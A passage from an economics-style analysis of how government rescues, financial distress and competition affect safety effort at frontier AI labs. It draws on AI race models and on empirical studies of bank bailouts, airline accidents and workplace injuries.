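The leading labs are no longer judgment-proof for accidents that an insurer might cover. In 2025, Trout considered a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that private insurers could pay, and concluded that it could bankrupt several independent labs. OpenAI and Anthropic have since built up more than six times that amount in cash and short-term investments. A new lab with a few billion dollars is still judgment-proof in Shavell's sense, and so is every independent lab for harm of $1 trillion. Google's shareholders have much more to lose, but a parent company can put a dangerous activity in a subsidiary with few assets. Shavell suggests three remedies, which are making such parents liable, regulating safety directly and requiring insurance.

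Risk-shifting requires a large fixed debt and a real chance of default. A lab's compute commitments can take the place of bank loans, with suppliers bearing the loss if its plans fail. But OpenAI was not close to default in late 2026, so its owners still had a great deal to lose. Risk-shifting would fit OpenAI much better if the company ran short of cash later in the decade.

The assumption that care brings in no revenue is true of only some safety work. Customers pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes, so a lab short of cash still has reason to work on reliability. Few customers would pay more for a model that is less likely to help a terrorist. A lab under financial pressure will therefore tend to cut precautions against rare disasters that hurt outsiders before it cuts testing that its customers notice.

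Trout thinks the independent labs worry more about falling behind competitors and losing their investors than about a rare and uncertain liability. If he is right, they are in the part of the Evans and Gilpatric model where care is lowest. But nobody has measured how much weight lab managers give each risk. Since Trout wrote, Anthropic has also started taking in more cash from its operations than it spends on them. For a lab with enough money to last several years, an extra $3 billion barely changes the chance of running out.

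None of the models allows for founders who care about more than money. Trout doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk, who founded xAI, would act much differently if his company had to keep $20 billion or even $80 billion in cash in case of an accident. He thinks the industry's leaders believe that whoever first builds AI as capable as people will decide humanity's future.

A founder with such beliefs might take a precaution because it protects people, even if it loses the company money. But a founder convinced that the world is safer with their own lab in the lead would see its bankruptcy as a disaster for everyone. In the Evans and Gilpatric model, that belief is like adding a huge sum to the value of survival, so the $3 billion cost hardly matters. The founder takes the precaution only if it reduces the chance of the lab failing through an accident by more than it raises the chance of commercial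 failure. Strong convictions therefore increase care at a well-funded lab and can reduce it at a struggling one.

Founders may also misjudge the danger. Trout expects overconfidence in a young industry full of start-ups. If the owners with $400 billion at stake put the chance of the accident at 0.2% instead of 2%, they would value the precaution that halves it at $0.4 billion instead of $4 billion. That error would reduce care more than a 50% chance of rescue would.

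If an AI system caused human extinction, no court could award damages and no government could rescue the lab. Labs therefore have no financial incentive to prevent extinction, so the prospect of a rescue can't weaken one. Their care against extinction depends on their leaders' values, those leaders' wish to stay alive, and regulation. Financial distress can still reduce that care, because precautions cost money. Expecting a rescue could also reduce it indirectly. Trout argues that measures against smaller catastrophes should also lower the risk of the largest ones if the two are linked, so a lab that tests less because it expects help with a $1 trillion accident may also miss signs of something worse.

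## Models of rescue and safety when labs compete

A lab that delays a release for safety pays for the extra testing and may also lose customers to a rival that didn't wait. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives this as an example of how competition sharpens the trade-off between speed and safety. When labs compete, a rescue also changes what a lab loses by coming second.

### A race between skill and recklessness

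Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team starts with a random level of skill between 0 and a maximum, μ, then chooses its level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the highest score wins. A team with skill 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with skill 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4. The winner's AI works well with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

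When μ is high, skill matters more than risk-taking, because cutting safety can't close most gaps in skill. The model also uses "enmity", e, to measure how much a team minds losing. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself. Each of n teams then wins with probability 1/n. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e to it. The cut also makes a disaster more likely if the team wins, which costs it ε/n on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost:

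s = μ/(en), or 1 if that is smaller

When μ and e are both 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the safety level falls to 0.2 and the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Adding teams raises the danger because each team is less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer a disaster caused by its own low safety, while cutting safety still helps it as much as before.

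Knowing more about skill also raises the danger. The table applies the model's formulas to a race with μ = 2 and e = 1.

| What teams know | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak realizes it can win only by taking risks. When everyone's skill is public, a leader with a close rival cuts safety to stay ahead. With a lead of 0.3, it chooses a safety level of 0.3 and causes a disaster 70% of the time.

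Adding teams can make the race safer if each team knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Under those conditions, only weak teams take risks, and the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. When μ is 5 and e is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to 1.3%.

The finding about knowledge depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Hidden capabilities make restraint harder to sustain in this model, because a firm can build a lead in secret before its rival reacts. Labs revise their plans constantly, so this model is probably the better guide to whether they should disclose their progress.

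### A safety delay with and without rescue

Suppose one of two equal labs is considering a safety delay that would cut its chance of winning from 50% to 30%. Winning is worth 100 to its owners, and losing means ruin, which costs them 40.

| | Expected payoff without the delay | Expected payoff with the delay | Cost of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing means ruin | 50 − 20 = 30 | 30 − 28 = 2 | 28 |
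| The state saves losers from ruin | 50 | 30 | 20 |

A certain rescue reduces the expected loss from the delay by 8, which is the 20-point fall in the chance of winning multiplied by the loss of 40 from ruin. The delay still carries an expected loss of 20, because the lab gives up part of its chance at the prize. If the owners think a rescue is only as likely as not, the expected loss is 24. A safety net can therefore reduce the pressure to race but not remove it.

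Suppose the delay also saves the owners 24 on average by preventing accidents. Without a promised bailout, the delay costs them 28, so they refuse it. If the state promises to rescue them from commercial failure only, the delay costs 20 and they accept. If the state would also cover half of their accident losses, the delay still costs 20 but saves them only 12, so they refuse. With the commercial rescue in place, they accept only if they bear at least five-sixths of their accident losses.

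A government safety net makes a lab more careful if it reduces the harm a delay does to the lab by more than it reduces the benefit. It reduces the harm most when safety work greatly lowers the lab's chance of winning the race and a loss would ruin it. It reduces the benefit most when the lab expects help after an accident.

The race model gives a similar result. If a disaster ruins both labs, again at a cost of 40 each, enmity is the gap between winning and losing divided by the gap between winning and a disaster. The table assumes two labs that know neither their own skill nor each other's, with μ at 1.

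| What the state covers | Enmity | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 140/140 = 1 | 50% |
| Losing the race | 100/140 = 0.71 | 30% |
| Losing the race and causing a disaster | 100/100 = 1 | 50% |

Bailing out labs that lose the race makes the race safer, but also covering labs' losses from disasters cancels the entire gain. Covering only disaster losses would be the worst option, because it would raise enmity to 1.4, above the range that Armstrong and colleagues analysed.

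As with a single lab, a rescue that cancels the shares leaves the owners' incentives unchanged, so a delay would still cost them 28. But founders and staff who care about the lab's survival might feel safer.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) supports the idea that losing ground makes competitors reckless. In the experiment, two players repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100, but players who won or tied for first risked a setback if they had often chosen unsafe development. Players turned to unsafe development when they fell behind. Because only those who finished first or tied could suffer the setback, a player who was far behind had little to lose, much like the owners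 of a nearly insolvent company. But nobody could go bankrupt in the game, so it doesn't test whether the prospect of a rescue would have led players who were behind to choose safe development more often.

### What public support would change in newer models

The race models published in 2026 leave out bankruptcy, but each includes something that public support would affect.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models how the amount of money each lab has affects safety. Labs in the model divide their resources between speed and safety, and extra resources always bring artificial general intelligence, or AGI (AI that matches people across most mental work), closer. Extra resources also make a catastrophe less likely if the number of labs is below a critical level, where labs expect to gain from reaching AGI, but more likely if it is above that level.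 Labs above that level keep racing even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. In the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. A subsidy could therefore improve safety if there are few labs and worsen it if there are many, but nobody knows the critical number for the real industry.

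*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan 2026) models a race in which each lab decides how much of its computing power to spend on research to make its models more capable. If there is no catastrophe, every lab, including the losers, keeps a basic value, and the winner also gets a prize worth three times as much. Gan assumes that three labs racing at full speed have a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the prize were only as large as the basic value, the labs would cut the share of computing power they spend on research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 49%.

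Only the ratio of the prize to the basic value affects the labs' choices, so a guarantee that tripled what every lab keeps would slow the race just as much. This is the best support in these models for the idea that a safety net can slow a race. But a catastrophe in Gan's model wipes out every lab's value, so the result assumes that no lab is rescued afterwards. The 75% is also an assumption, and Gan repeats the main results with 25%.

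In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms have a reason to hold back because a disaster would end their profits. Safety knowledge improves at a fixed pace, and a firm whose technology gets ahead of it risks a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. When the risk is low, both firms race. When it is high, they can sustain mutual restraint but not a race. At levels in between, they can sustain either. If the government restored both firms' profits after half of all disasters, the firms would behave as if disasters were half as likely. Expecting a rescue could therefore lead them to race instead of holding back, even though the danger to everyone else was the same.

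*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models how the share of harm a firm pays for affects when it releases its AI. A firm without rivals releases at the right time for society if its share of the harm equals its share of the benefits. A lab that earns a third of the benefits should therefore pay for a third of the harm. If a rescue halved that payment, the lab would have reason to release too early. With two firms, matching the shares may not prevent early release, because the first to release gets more of the market. But if laboratory tests are unreliable, each firm may wait for the other to try its technology on the public first, so useful products arrive too late.

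### Why labs that fail together are more likely to get help

Farhi and Tirole (2012), in *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts*, show how an expected rescue can lead many firms to take the same risk. In their model, banks borrow short-term, and the central bank can help them in a crisis by cutting interest rates. The cut affects the whole economy, and its side effects are about as large whether one bank is in trouble or fifty, so the central bank helps only if many are in trouble. A bank that fails alone cannot expect help, which gives each bank a reason to take the same risk as the others.

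Suppose a broad lending programme for AI companies would cost the government $80 billion however many labs needed it, and each of two labs would do $50 billion of damage to outsiders if it collapsed. The government would let one lab fail alone, because the programme costs more than the damage, but it would rescue both if they failed together, because the damage would then be $100 billion. Suppose also that each lab has a 10% chance of failing, and that failure without a rescue costs its owners $40 billion. If the labs' risks are independent, each has a 9% chance of failing alone, which costs its owners $3.6 billion on average. If the labs rely on the same lenders, suppliers and sales forecasts, they fail only together and the government saves them both. Each lab would therefore pay up to $3.6 billion to be exposed to the same risks as its rival.

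Frontier labs already share many risks because they depend on Nvidia, a few cloud companies and many of the same private lenders, and some rent computing power from one another. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026) warns that disappointing demand would force cuts across the industry just as competition intensified. The race also pushes labs to overspend at the same time. In the model in *Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race* (2026), firms overinvest to stay ahead, most of the investments don't pay off, and AI loans run into trouble much as student loans have.

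Sharing suppliers and lenders doesn't prove that labs are counting on a rescue. They buy Nvidia's chips because the chips are good, and they use the same lenders because few others can lend so much. Whatever their reasons, shared risks make a joint failure more likely, and a government would find a joint failure harder to ignore than a single lab's. Once some labs depend on the same lenders, the others also have less reason to pay extra to borrow elsewhere.

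The chance to buy a failed rival works against this. Farhi and Tirole describe work by Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, who found that banks try to avoid each other's risks if the survivor can profit by taking over the failed bank. In the two-lab example, a lab would prefer independent risks if buying its failed rival were worth more than $40 billion to it. A government could encourage labs to take independent risks by helping healthy labs buy failed ones instead of rescuing every failed lab, but the industry would then have fewer labs.

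Splitting large labs into small ones wouldn't solve the problem. Farhi and Tirole find no benefit from breaking up banks, because small banks that take the same risk create the same crisis. They recommend limiting short-term debt, starting with the firms a government would be most tempted to save. Labs' long-term compute contracts are less likely than overnight loans to cause a sudden panic, so their theory fits the cloud companies and their lenders better than the labs.

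Shared technology could have a similar effect on accidents. If several labs train their models in similar ways, the same flaw could cause accidents at all of them, and a government might cap the claims against them so that the industry survives. A lab that used an unusual method and had an accident alone would be less likely to get this relief. Choi and colleagues also find that similar technology makes premature release more likely, for a different reason. If one firm's system turns out to be safe, its rival's probably is too, so a firm that waits is more likely to face a successful competitor that is already established.

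### How protecting one lab affects its rivals

Suppose the government guarantees one of two equal labs against commercial ruin, but not against accidents. The guarantee makes loans cheaper for the protected lab, which buys more chips and raises its chance of winning from 50% to 60%. The unprotected lab's chance falls to 40%, and its expected payoff falls from 30 to 16.

The guarantee leaves the unprotected lab with less to lose from a ruinous accident. Before the guarantee, such an accident would have cost its owners the 30 they expected plus the 40 that ruin costs, or 70 in total. Now it would cost them 56. A precaution that cuts the chance of such an accident by ten percentage points is therefore worth 5.6 to them instead of 7. The protected lab expects 60 and would lose 100 in an accident, so the same precaution is worth 10 to it. If the guarantee also covered accidents, the protected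 lab would lose only 60, and the precaution would be worth 6. A guarantee that covers only commercial failure thus makes the protected lab more careful and its rival less careful, while one that also covers accidents makes both less careful.

The protected lab might use its security to slow down, but Gan finds that one lab's restraint achieves little. If one of three labs almost stopped its research, the other two would still devote 35% of their computing power to research, down from 50%. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction that a common rule for all three would achieve.

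### Rich parents, mergers and new labs

Even if the government promises no lab a rescue, Google DeepMind has a parent that can absorb its losses. In the earlier example, a safety delay would cost a lab with such a parent 20 and an independent rival 28. The parent's money can also help the lab expand. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) points out that high fixed costs favour firms that can finance large projects themselves or reserve scarce capacity years ahead, and that better models then bring in revenue for the next round of spending.

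Independent labs therefore have a reason to sell to a parent company. A lab with an even chance of winning is worth 30 to its owners if losing means ruin, but 50 to a buyer that can lose without further damage. Both sides gain from a sale at any price in between. Two independent labs would gain even more by merging. They are worth 60 separately and 100 together, because the merged lab is certain to win and nobody faces ruin.

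A struggling lab would probably get a worse deal. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) predicts that a failing frontier lab would find a buyer rather than close, though its operating costs and pace of development would change. Trout warns that a start-up whose growth stalls may have to sell to owners who will pursue growth more aggressively. A richer owner has the money to be more cautious, but may have bought the lab to win the AI race. OpenAI and Anthropic each have enough cash to avoid a forced sale for now, so smaller labs would face this pressure first.

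A safety net for every lab would help independent labs stay independent, but it would also attract new ones. If failure means ruin, a newcomer with a 20% chance of winning has an expected gain of 20 from winning and an expected loss of 32 from failing. It stays out because it expects to lose 12 overall, and it would need at least a 29% chance of winning to break even. With rescue, it expects to gain 20 and enters. Protecting every lab could therefore ease the pressure on each existing lab but still make the race more dangerous by adding competitors. Protecting only established labs would avoid this, but newcomers would then struggle to compete with them for loans.

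### Would fewer labs be safer?

Most of the race models suggest that fewer labs would be safer. In Gan's main scenario, two labs take 28 months to get from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 53% chance of catastrophe. Three labs take 18 months, with a 75% chance, and four or five take about 15 months, with an 81% chance. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that when the same resources are split among more firms, less goes to safety and more to speed. Trout thinks the industry underinvests in safety research. A merged lab would have less reason to do so, because it would sell more and keep more of the benefit of that research.

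Others see less reason to expect this. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which models AI developers that sell to other businesses, suggests that the number of developers shouldn't qualitatively change its results. That argument applies better to safety that customers pay for than to preventing harm to outsiders. Evidence from other industries is mixed. Trout cites a 1986 study that found more investment in pollution control in concentrated industries, and a later one that contradicted it.

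A merger between labs could slow the race, but it would also make each remaining lab harder to replace, so those labs could be more confident of a government rescue. An undetected flaw at one lab would also reach more users.

In the models, a common limit on speed is safer than mergers. Gan's model puts the chance of catastrophe at 6% with three labs under such a limit, compared with 53% with two labs racing. The limit would have to bind every lab, because each could gain by breaking it. The model also leaves out foreign competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest another option, a cautious public lab, which could lead private labs to take more care.

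Labs could also cooperate on safety while remaining separate companies. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, proposes joint testing, shared information and pooled resources, but warns that fear of American competition law may deter labs. This cooperation would spread the cost of safety research without reducing the number of labs that could take over from one that failed.

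## Studies of risk and safety in banks, airlines and other industries

A guarantee weakens lenders' scrutiny but can also give a firm's owners more to lose, so theory alone doesn't show whether it makes the firm more or less careful. Economists have tested this mostly on banks, because governments often rescue them and regulators keep detailed records. Other researchers have studied whether airlines, factories and nuclear plants become more dangerous when they are short of money.

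### German savings banks lose their guarantee

Until 2001 a public guarantee covered the debts of Germany's savings banks, which belong to local governments. Private banks complained that it gave the savings banks an unfair advantage, and in July 2001, after a lawsuit, the European Union ordered Germany to phase out the guarantee. Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2012), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk Taking*, compared how 452 savings banks behaved before and after the decision. Governments usually introduce guarantees during a financial crisis, when banks are changing their behaviour for other reasons too. Here a legal dispute ended the guarantee when Germany had no banking crisis. The banks were also too small for anyone to expect a special rescue in its place.

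The study covers 87,702 of the banks' business customers from 1996 to 2006 and scores each customer's risk from its own accounts. After the decision, the average customer's score was 7.7% better and the average loan was 17.5% smaller. Customers also paid 0.88 percentage points more interest, although they were now safer borrowers. The savings banks dropped some of their riskiest customers, but credit quality improved more among new customers than among existing ones.

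A general trend could have produced the same pattern, so Gropp and colleagues also looked at 877 German banks that the guarantee had never covered.

| | Savings banks, 1995–2000 | Savings banks, 2001–06 | Other banks, 1995–2000 | Other banks, 2001–06 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from insolvency (higher is safer) | 3.18 | 3.68 | 4.26 | 3.62 |
| Variability of the return on assets | 0.23% | 0.16% | 0.14% | 0.29% |

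The savings banks became safer while the other banks became riskier, but this comparison probably overstates the effect of the guarantee. Both groups lend to local businesses, so some of the risky customers that savings banks turned away must have gone to the other banks and made them riskier. Germany also had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which may have hit the two groups differently. The study mainly shows how banks prepare to lose protection, since the guarantee still covered most new debt until July 2005.

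The evidence that lenders forced the change is weaker. In the twelve weeks after the decision, the interest investors demanded on savings banks' bonds rose slightly, from 0.45 to 0.51 percentage points above the risk-free rate, while the gap for other banks' bonds barely changed. But the guarantee still covered bonds that the savings banks had already issued, so it is unclear why their price changed. Better evidence is that savings banks came to rely more on insured deposits and less on debt whose holders watch a bank's risk closely.

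### Banks that expected a rescue

Labs have no written guarantee that could be withdrawn, so firms that merely expect help are a closer comparison. Dam and Koetter (2012), in *Bank Bailouts and Moral Hazard*, studied such expectations among German banks from 1995 to 2006. The 2011 version of the paper, *Bank bailouts, interventions, and moral hazard*, covers 3,517 banks, nearly every bank in the country. In an average year, 8% of them were in danger of failing without support. About three-quarters of these got new capital, and the rest merged with healthier banks. The capital came from insurance funds run by the banking associations, not from the government.

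Rescued banks are in trouble by definition, so comparing them with other banks would make any rescue look harmful. Dam and Koetter instead first estimated each bank's chance of being rescued, partly from local conditions that shouldn't affect how it lends. For example, rescues were rarer around state elections and more common in states where many banks had been rescued the year before. They then checked whether banks with a higher chance of rescue got into trouble more often.

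A 10-percentage-point increase in a bank's expected chance of rescue raised its yearly chance of distress by about 0.7 points. A bank that put its chance of rescue at 89% had a 9.9% chance of distress each year, compared with 6.2% for a bank that put it at 38%. The published version of the paper reports a smaller gap, 9.4% against 6.6%.

This result holds only if the local facts have no other connection with risk, which is doubtful for some of them. The regional associations that run the insurance funds for savings and cooperative banks also audit those banks. A lenient association might both rescue more banks and overlook more bad lending, and the effects of poor supervision would then look like banks gambling on a rescue. The effect also comes mostly from small cooperative banks. Dam and Koetter found no significant effect among publicly incorporated banks, but these were only 4% of the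 sample, too few to show much.

Dam and Koetter also tested whether supervisors could weaken the link between expected rescue and distress. The German supervisor can warn a bank, restrict its business, fine it, or act against its managers, for instance by rejecting an appointment or limiting what a manager may decide. Warnings made no difference. Action against managers weakened the link, cutting the average chance of distress by about 0.6 percentage points, and fines had a smaller and less certain effect. When Dam and Koetter measured risk in other ways, such as by the share of bad loans, fines still helped but action against managers did not.

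### American banks approved for aid in 2008

*Safer Ratios, Riskier Portfolios* (Duchin and Sosyura, 2012) examines 521 listed American banks eligible for capital from TARP, the government's crisis fund. Of these, 416 applied and 329 won approval. The paper compares approved banks with rejected ones that had similar finances.

Approved banks didn't lend noticeably more than rejected banks, but they lent to riskier borrowers. They became 4.9 percentage points more likely than rejected banks to grant a mortgage that was large relative to the borrower's income. They also bought more risky securities and fewer Treasury bonds. Their ratio of capital to assets rose by 13.6% relative to rejected banks, so they looked safer by the measure regulators watched most closely. But their estimated risk of default rose by 21.4%, because the extra risk in their loans and securities outweighed the extra capital.

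Fifty-one of the approved banks never took the money, and they increased their risk about as much as those that did, so the cash and its conditions can't be the main explanation. Duchin and Sosyura think that approval showed which banks the government would probably help again. A lab that has received no public money, but that officials have publicly described as vital, is in a similar position to the approved banks that never took the money.

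The study's main weakness is that the Treasury didn't choose banks at random. It tended to reject weak banks, which may have had to cut their risks to survive, so approved banks would look reckless only by comparison. Duchin and Sosyura tried to correct for this by using banks' local ties to members of the House finance committees, which made approval more likely for reasons unrelated to a bank's health. The results were similar. The study also covers only the two years or so after the crisis, but a study by Del Viva and colleagues covering 1980 to 2014 also found that bailouts encouraged rescued banks to take risks, according to Esade's *Risky business*.

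Duchin and Sosyura cite work by Allen Berger and colleagues, who found that German banks generally took less risk after regulators made them accept new capital. The effect differed from that in the United States, probably because the help meant something different. Approval for help in the United States signalled that the government thought a bank worth saving, while German support was compulsory, went to the weakest 7% of banks and put them under close watch. This fits with Dam and Koetter's finding, because a bank can take more risk while it expects a rescue and become cautious once its rescuers are watching it.

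### The rivals of protected banks

A guarantee for one firm can also change how its competitors behave. *Competition, Risk-Shifting, and Public Bail-out Policies* (Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel, 2010) tested this with 2003 data on more than 5,000 banks in thirty countries. The credit rating agency Fitch rates how likely banks are to get outside support. The study turned these ratings into probabilities, from 0 for banks that could not rely on help to 1 for those almost certain to get it. For each bank, it then multiplied each competitor's market share by that competitor's probability of rescue and added up the results to get a protected share. If one competitor had 40% of the market and was certain to be rescued, and another had 20% and an even chance, the protected share would be 50%.

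When the protected share was 10 percentage points higher, a bank's problem loans were higher by 0.56% of its assets, a large difference given the average of 2.8%. Banks with protected rivals also held less capital. The likely reason is that protected banks undercut their competitors, which then have less to lose. Allowing for differences between types of bank, such as savings and commercial banks, reduces the effect on problem loans by about a quarter.

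Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel's study of thirty countries found that a bank's own protection made it no riskier, and by some measures made it safer, unless the state owned the bank. German savings banks belong to local governments, so their behaviour fits this exception. Dam and Koetter's results don't, because protection increased risk most among cooperative banks, which belong to their members. The methods may explain part of the disagreement. Dam and Koetter used twelve years of official records of distress in one country, while Gropp, Hakenes and Schnabel compared countries in a single year, which makes it hard to rule out other national differences. The thirty-country study also assumed that private banks without a rating had no chance of rescue, although in Germany the insurance funds rescued many small ones.

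The effect on rivals is less certain than the effect on banks that lose a guarantee. If protected competitors make a bank riskier, other German banks should have become safer when the savings banks lost their guarantee, but they became riskier. The recession and the arrival of customers whom savings banks had turned away might explain this.

### Airline profits and accidents

All of this concerns bad loans, which cost lenders and taxpayers money but don't injure anybody. Airlines have some of the best data on physical safety, because crashes are very hard to hide. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studies 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986, and relates each airline's accidents in a year to its operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs) in the year before. Using the previous year's margin avoids blaming low profits for an accident that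 caused them. The paper also accounts for the number and length of flights, the airline's experience, its share of international flights and the harsh conditions in Alaska.

Rose found that airlines with lower profits had higher accident rates, and that the link was stronger among smaller airlines. Less profitable airlines also had more "incidents", which are hazardous events that end without serious injury or damage. Earlier studies had found little connection, probably because accidents are rare and the studies covered too few years. The average airline in Rose's data had only 1.3 accidents a year, and one fatal accident every six years. Bad management might also explain the link between profits and safety, by causing both poor finances and poor maintenance.

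Accidents are so rare that large changes in safety can go unnoticed. The airlines Rose studied had about three accidents per million departures in the early 1980s, so an airline with 200,000 flights a year could expect 0.6 accidents. If cutting maintenance doubled its accident risk, it could expect 1.2, but it would still have a 30% chance of having none that year. Incidents are nearly thirty times as common, so changes in their rate are easier to detect. However, airlines report incidents themselves, and Rose warns that a careful airline may report more of them than a careless one.

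A later study by the management scholar Peter Madsen, covering 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, found instead that airlines were safest when their results were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal, in either direction, was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Accidents were therefore most likely at airlines close to their goal, where a small saving can decide whether managers reach it.

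Rose measured how profitable an airline was, while Madsen measured whether its profits were higher or lower than usual. An airline with chronically low profits that is having a normal year would count as strained in Rose's study but not in Madsen's. If both are right, chronically low profits make an airline more dangerous, and so does pressure to reach a goal that is barely within reach. A lab that must meet a revenue forecast before selling shares would face that pressure even if it had plenty of cash.

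Georges Dionne and colleagues found in 1997 that debt affected accidents only at airlines that owed more than their assets were worth, according to *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016). This fits the theory that owners gamble once they have little left to lose, and it suggests that debt alone won't make a solvent lab careless.

### Debt and injuries at work

Over 3.5 million work-related injuries and illnesses occur in the United States each year. Cohn and Wardlaw matched a government survey of individual workplaces from 2002 to 2009 to the financial accounts of the companies that owned them. A typical increase in debt relative to assets (one standard deviation) raised injuries the following year by 5.6% of the average rate, and injuries that kept people off work by 6.5%. This effect was larger than the one earlier studies had found for safety inspections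 that end in a fine.

Firms with dangerous machinery may borrow more because the machinery is good collateral, so the link with debt doesn't prove that debt causes injuries. For better evidence of causation, Cohn and Wardlaw looked at three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax break on profits brought home from abroad, the financial crisis of 2007–08, and large swings in the oil price. Injuries generally fell at companies that gained cash and rose at those that lost it, especially where debt was already high. A typical increase in cash flow reduced the injury rate by roughly 8% to 12%.

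The three events affected largely different companies, so a single hidden cause is unlikely to explain all of them. The study is the best evidence that a shortage of money itself reduces safety, but its weakness is that companies did not receive the gains and losses at random. In a simpler comparison, companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared once the study compared each workplace only with itself over time.

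In *Debt, Operating Margin, and Investment in Workplace Safety*, Filer and Golbe (2003) found almost the opposite effect of debt. They studied safety inspections in thirteen large American industries from 1972 to 1987. Among firms with low margins, those with more debt had safer workplaces. Higher profits were also associated with greater safety, but only among the least profitable firms.

The results differ partly because the two studies measured safety differently. Filer and Golbe relied on records of broken safety rules, while Cohn and Wardlaw counted injuries. A company in financial trouble might train its staff less and work them longer without breaking any rule that an inspector checks. Cohn and Wardlaw also point out that the earlier study used a small sample and didn't account for permanent differences between firms. The later result deserves more weight because injuries are closer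 to what the public cares about and the study could compare the same workplace in different years. But the earlier study may have found a real effect, since firms that are heavily in debt and barely profitable have good reason to avoid a fine.

Lenders don't necessarily push for safety either. When a company breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain more say over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that working conditions then tend to get worse, and attributes this to the lenders' pressure to cut costs. Lenders may care more about getting repaid next year than about preventing a rare accident later on, even if they could lose money in the accident. A lab whose lenders gained this kind of influence could therefore lose part of its safety budget.

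Cohn and Wardlaw also explain why safety spending is easy to cut. It costs money now, pays off slowly, and mostly prevents accidents that might never have happened, so managers struggle to justify it to investors. Even rich companies can spend too little on safety. In 2005, when BP was one of the world's most profitable companies, an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers. Federal investigators partly blamed a decision to save money by not replacing a worn valve. A lab with a wealthy parent company could also have a tight safety budget.

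### Bankruptcy and a change of owner

Gordon Phillips and Giorgo Sertsios studied American airlines in *How Do Firm Financial Conditions Affect Product Quality and Pricing?* (2013). Airlines in financial distress lost more luggage and arrived late more often, but their service improved once they were in bankruptcy. Protection from creditors leaves a bankrupt airline with cash to run its flights, and it must win back customers to survive.

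The worst period was therefore before the filing. A rescue that only kept a lab out of bankruptcy for another year could prolong that period. But passengers notice lost luggage at once, so an airline has a strong reason to fix it. The study doesn't show that bankrupt airlines also restored precautions that passengers couldn't see.

Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) examines how the profit motive, rather than a shortage of money, affects safety. About half of America's nuclear reactors passed from utilities with regulated prices to companies that sold power at market prices, and some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. Hausman compared these reactors with those the utilities had kept and found no decline in safety. By several measures safety improved, even though the reactors produced more electricity.

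A reactor owner who sells electricity at market prices loses a lot of money whenever the reactor shuts down unexpectedly, so repairs that prevent shutdowns pay for themselves. Federal inspectors also work at every plant. The study measured events such as emergency shutdowns and fires, because serious meltdowns are too rare to compare across owners. It suggests that profit-seeking companies can be careful when carelessness would interrupt their sales. At AI labs, this incentive applies only to faults that customers notice.

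### How much carries over to AI labs

The bank studies apply best to a lab's financial decisions. A lab that orders computing capacity is betting on future revenue, much as a bank that makes a loan is betting on the borrower, and the studies give some reason to expect labs to order more if the state would cover the losses. The size of the effect in banks doesn't apply to labs, because banks borrow most of the money they use, while the leading labs have raised a great deal from shareholders, whom a guarantee on debt does not protect. The companies that borrow to build data centres for the labs are more like banks, so the expectation of a rescue may affect them more than the labs.

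Duchin and Sosyura's finding about capital ratios is also relevant to public support that depends on test results. The banks improved the ratios that regulators watched while taking more risk that the ratios didn't measure. A lab could similarly do well on a fixed set of safety tests while cutting work on dangers the tests don't cover.

The studies of accidents are harder to apply because they depend on counting accidents. Suppose financial strain doubled a lab's yearly chance of causing a catastrophe from 1% to 2%. Over twenty years, five labs would cause one catastrophe on average without the strain and two with it. The chance of seeing exactly one would be 37% without the strain and 27% with it, so even 100 lab-years of data would barely distinguish the two cases. Researchers could count smaller incidents instead, as Rose did, but they would face the same problem with self-reporting, because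 the labs that looked hardest for incidents and published what they found might seem the most dangerous.

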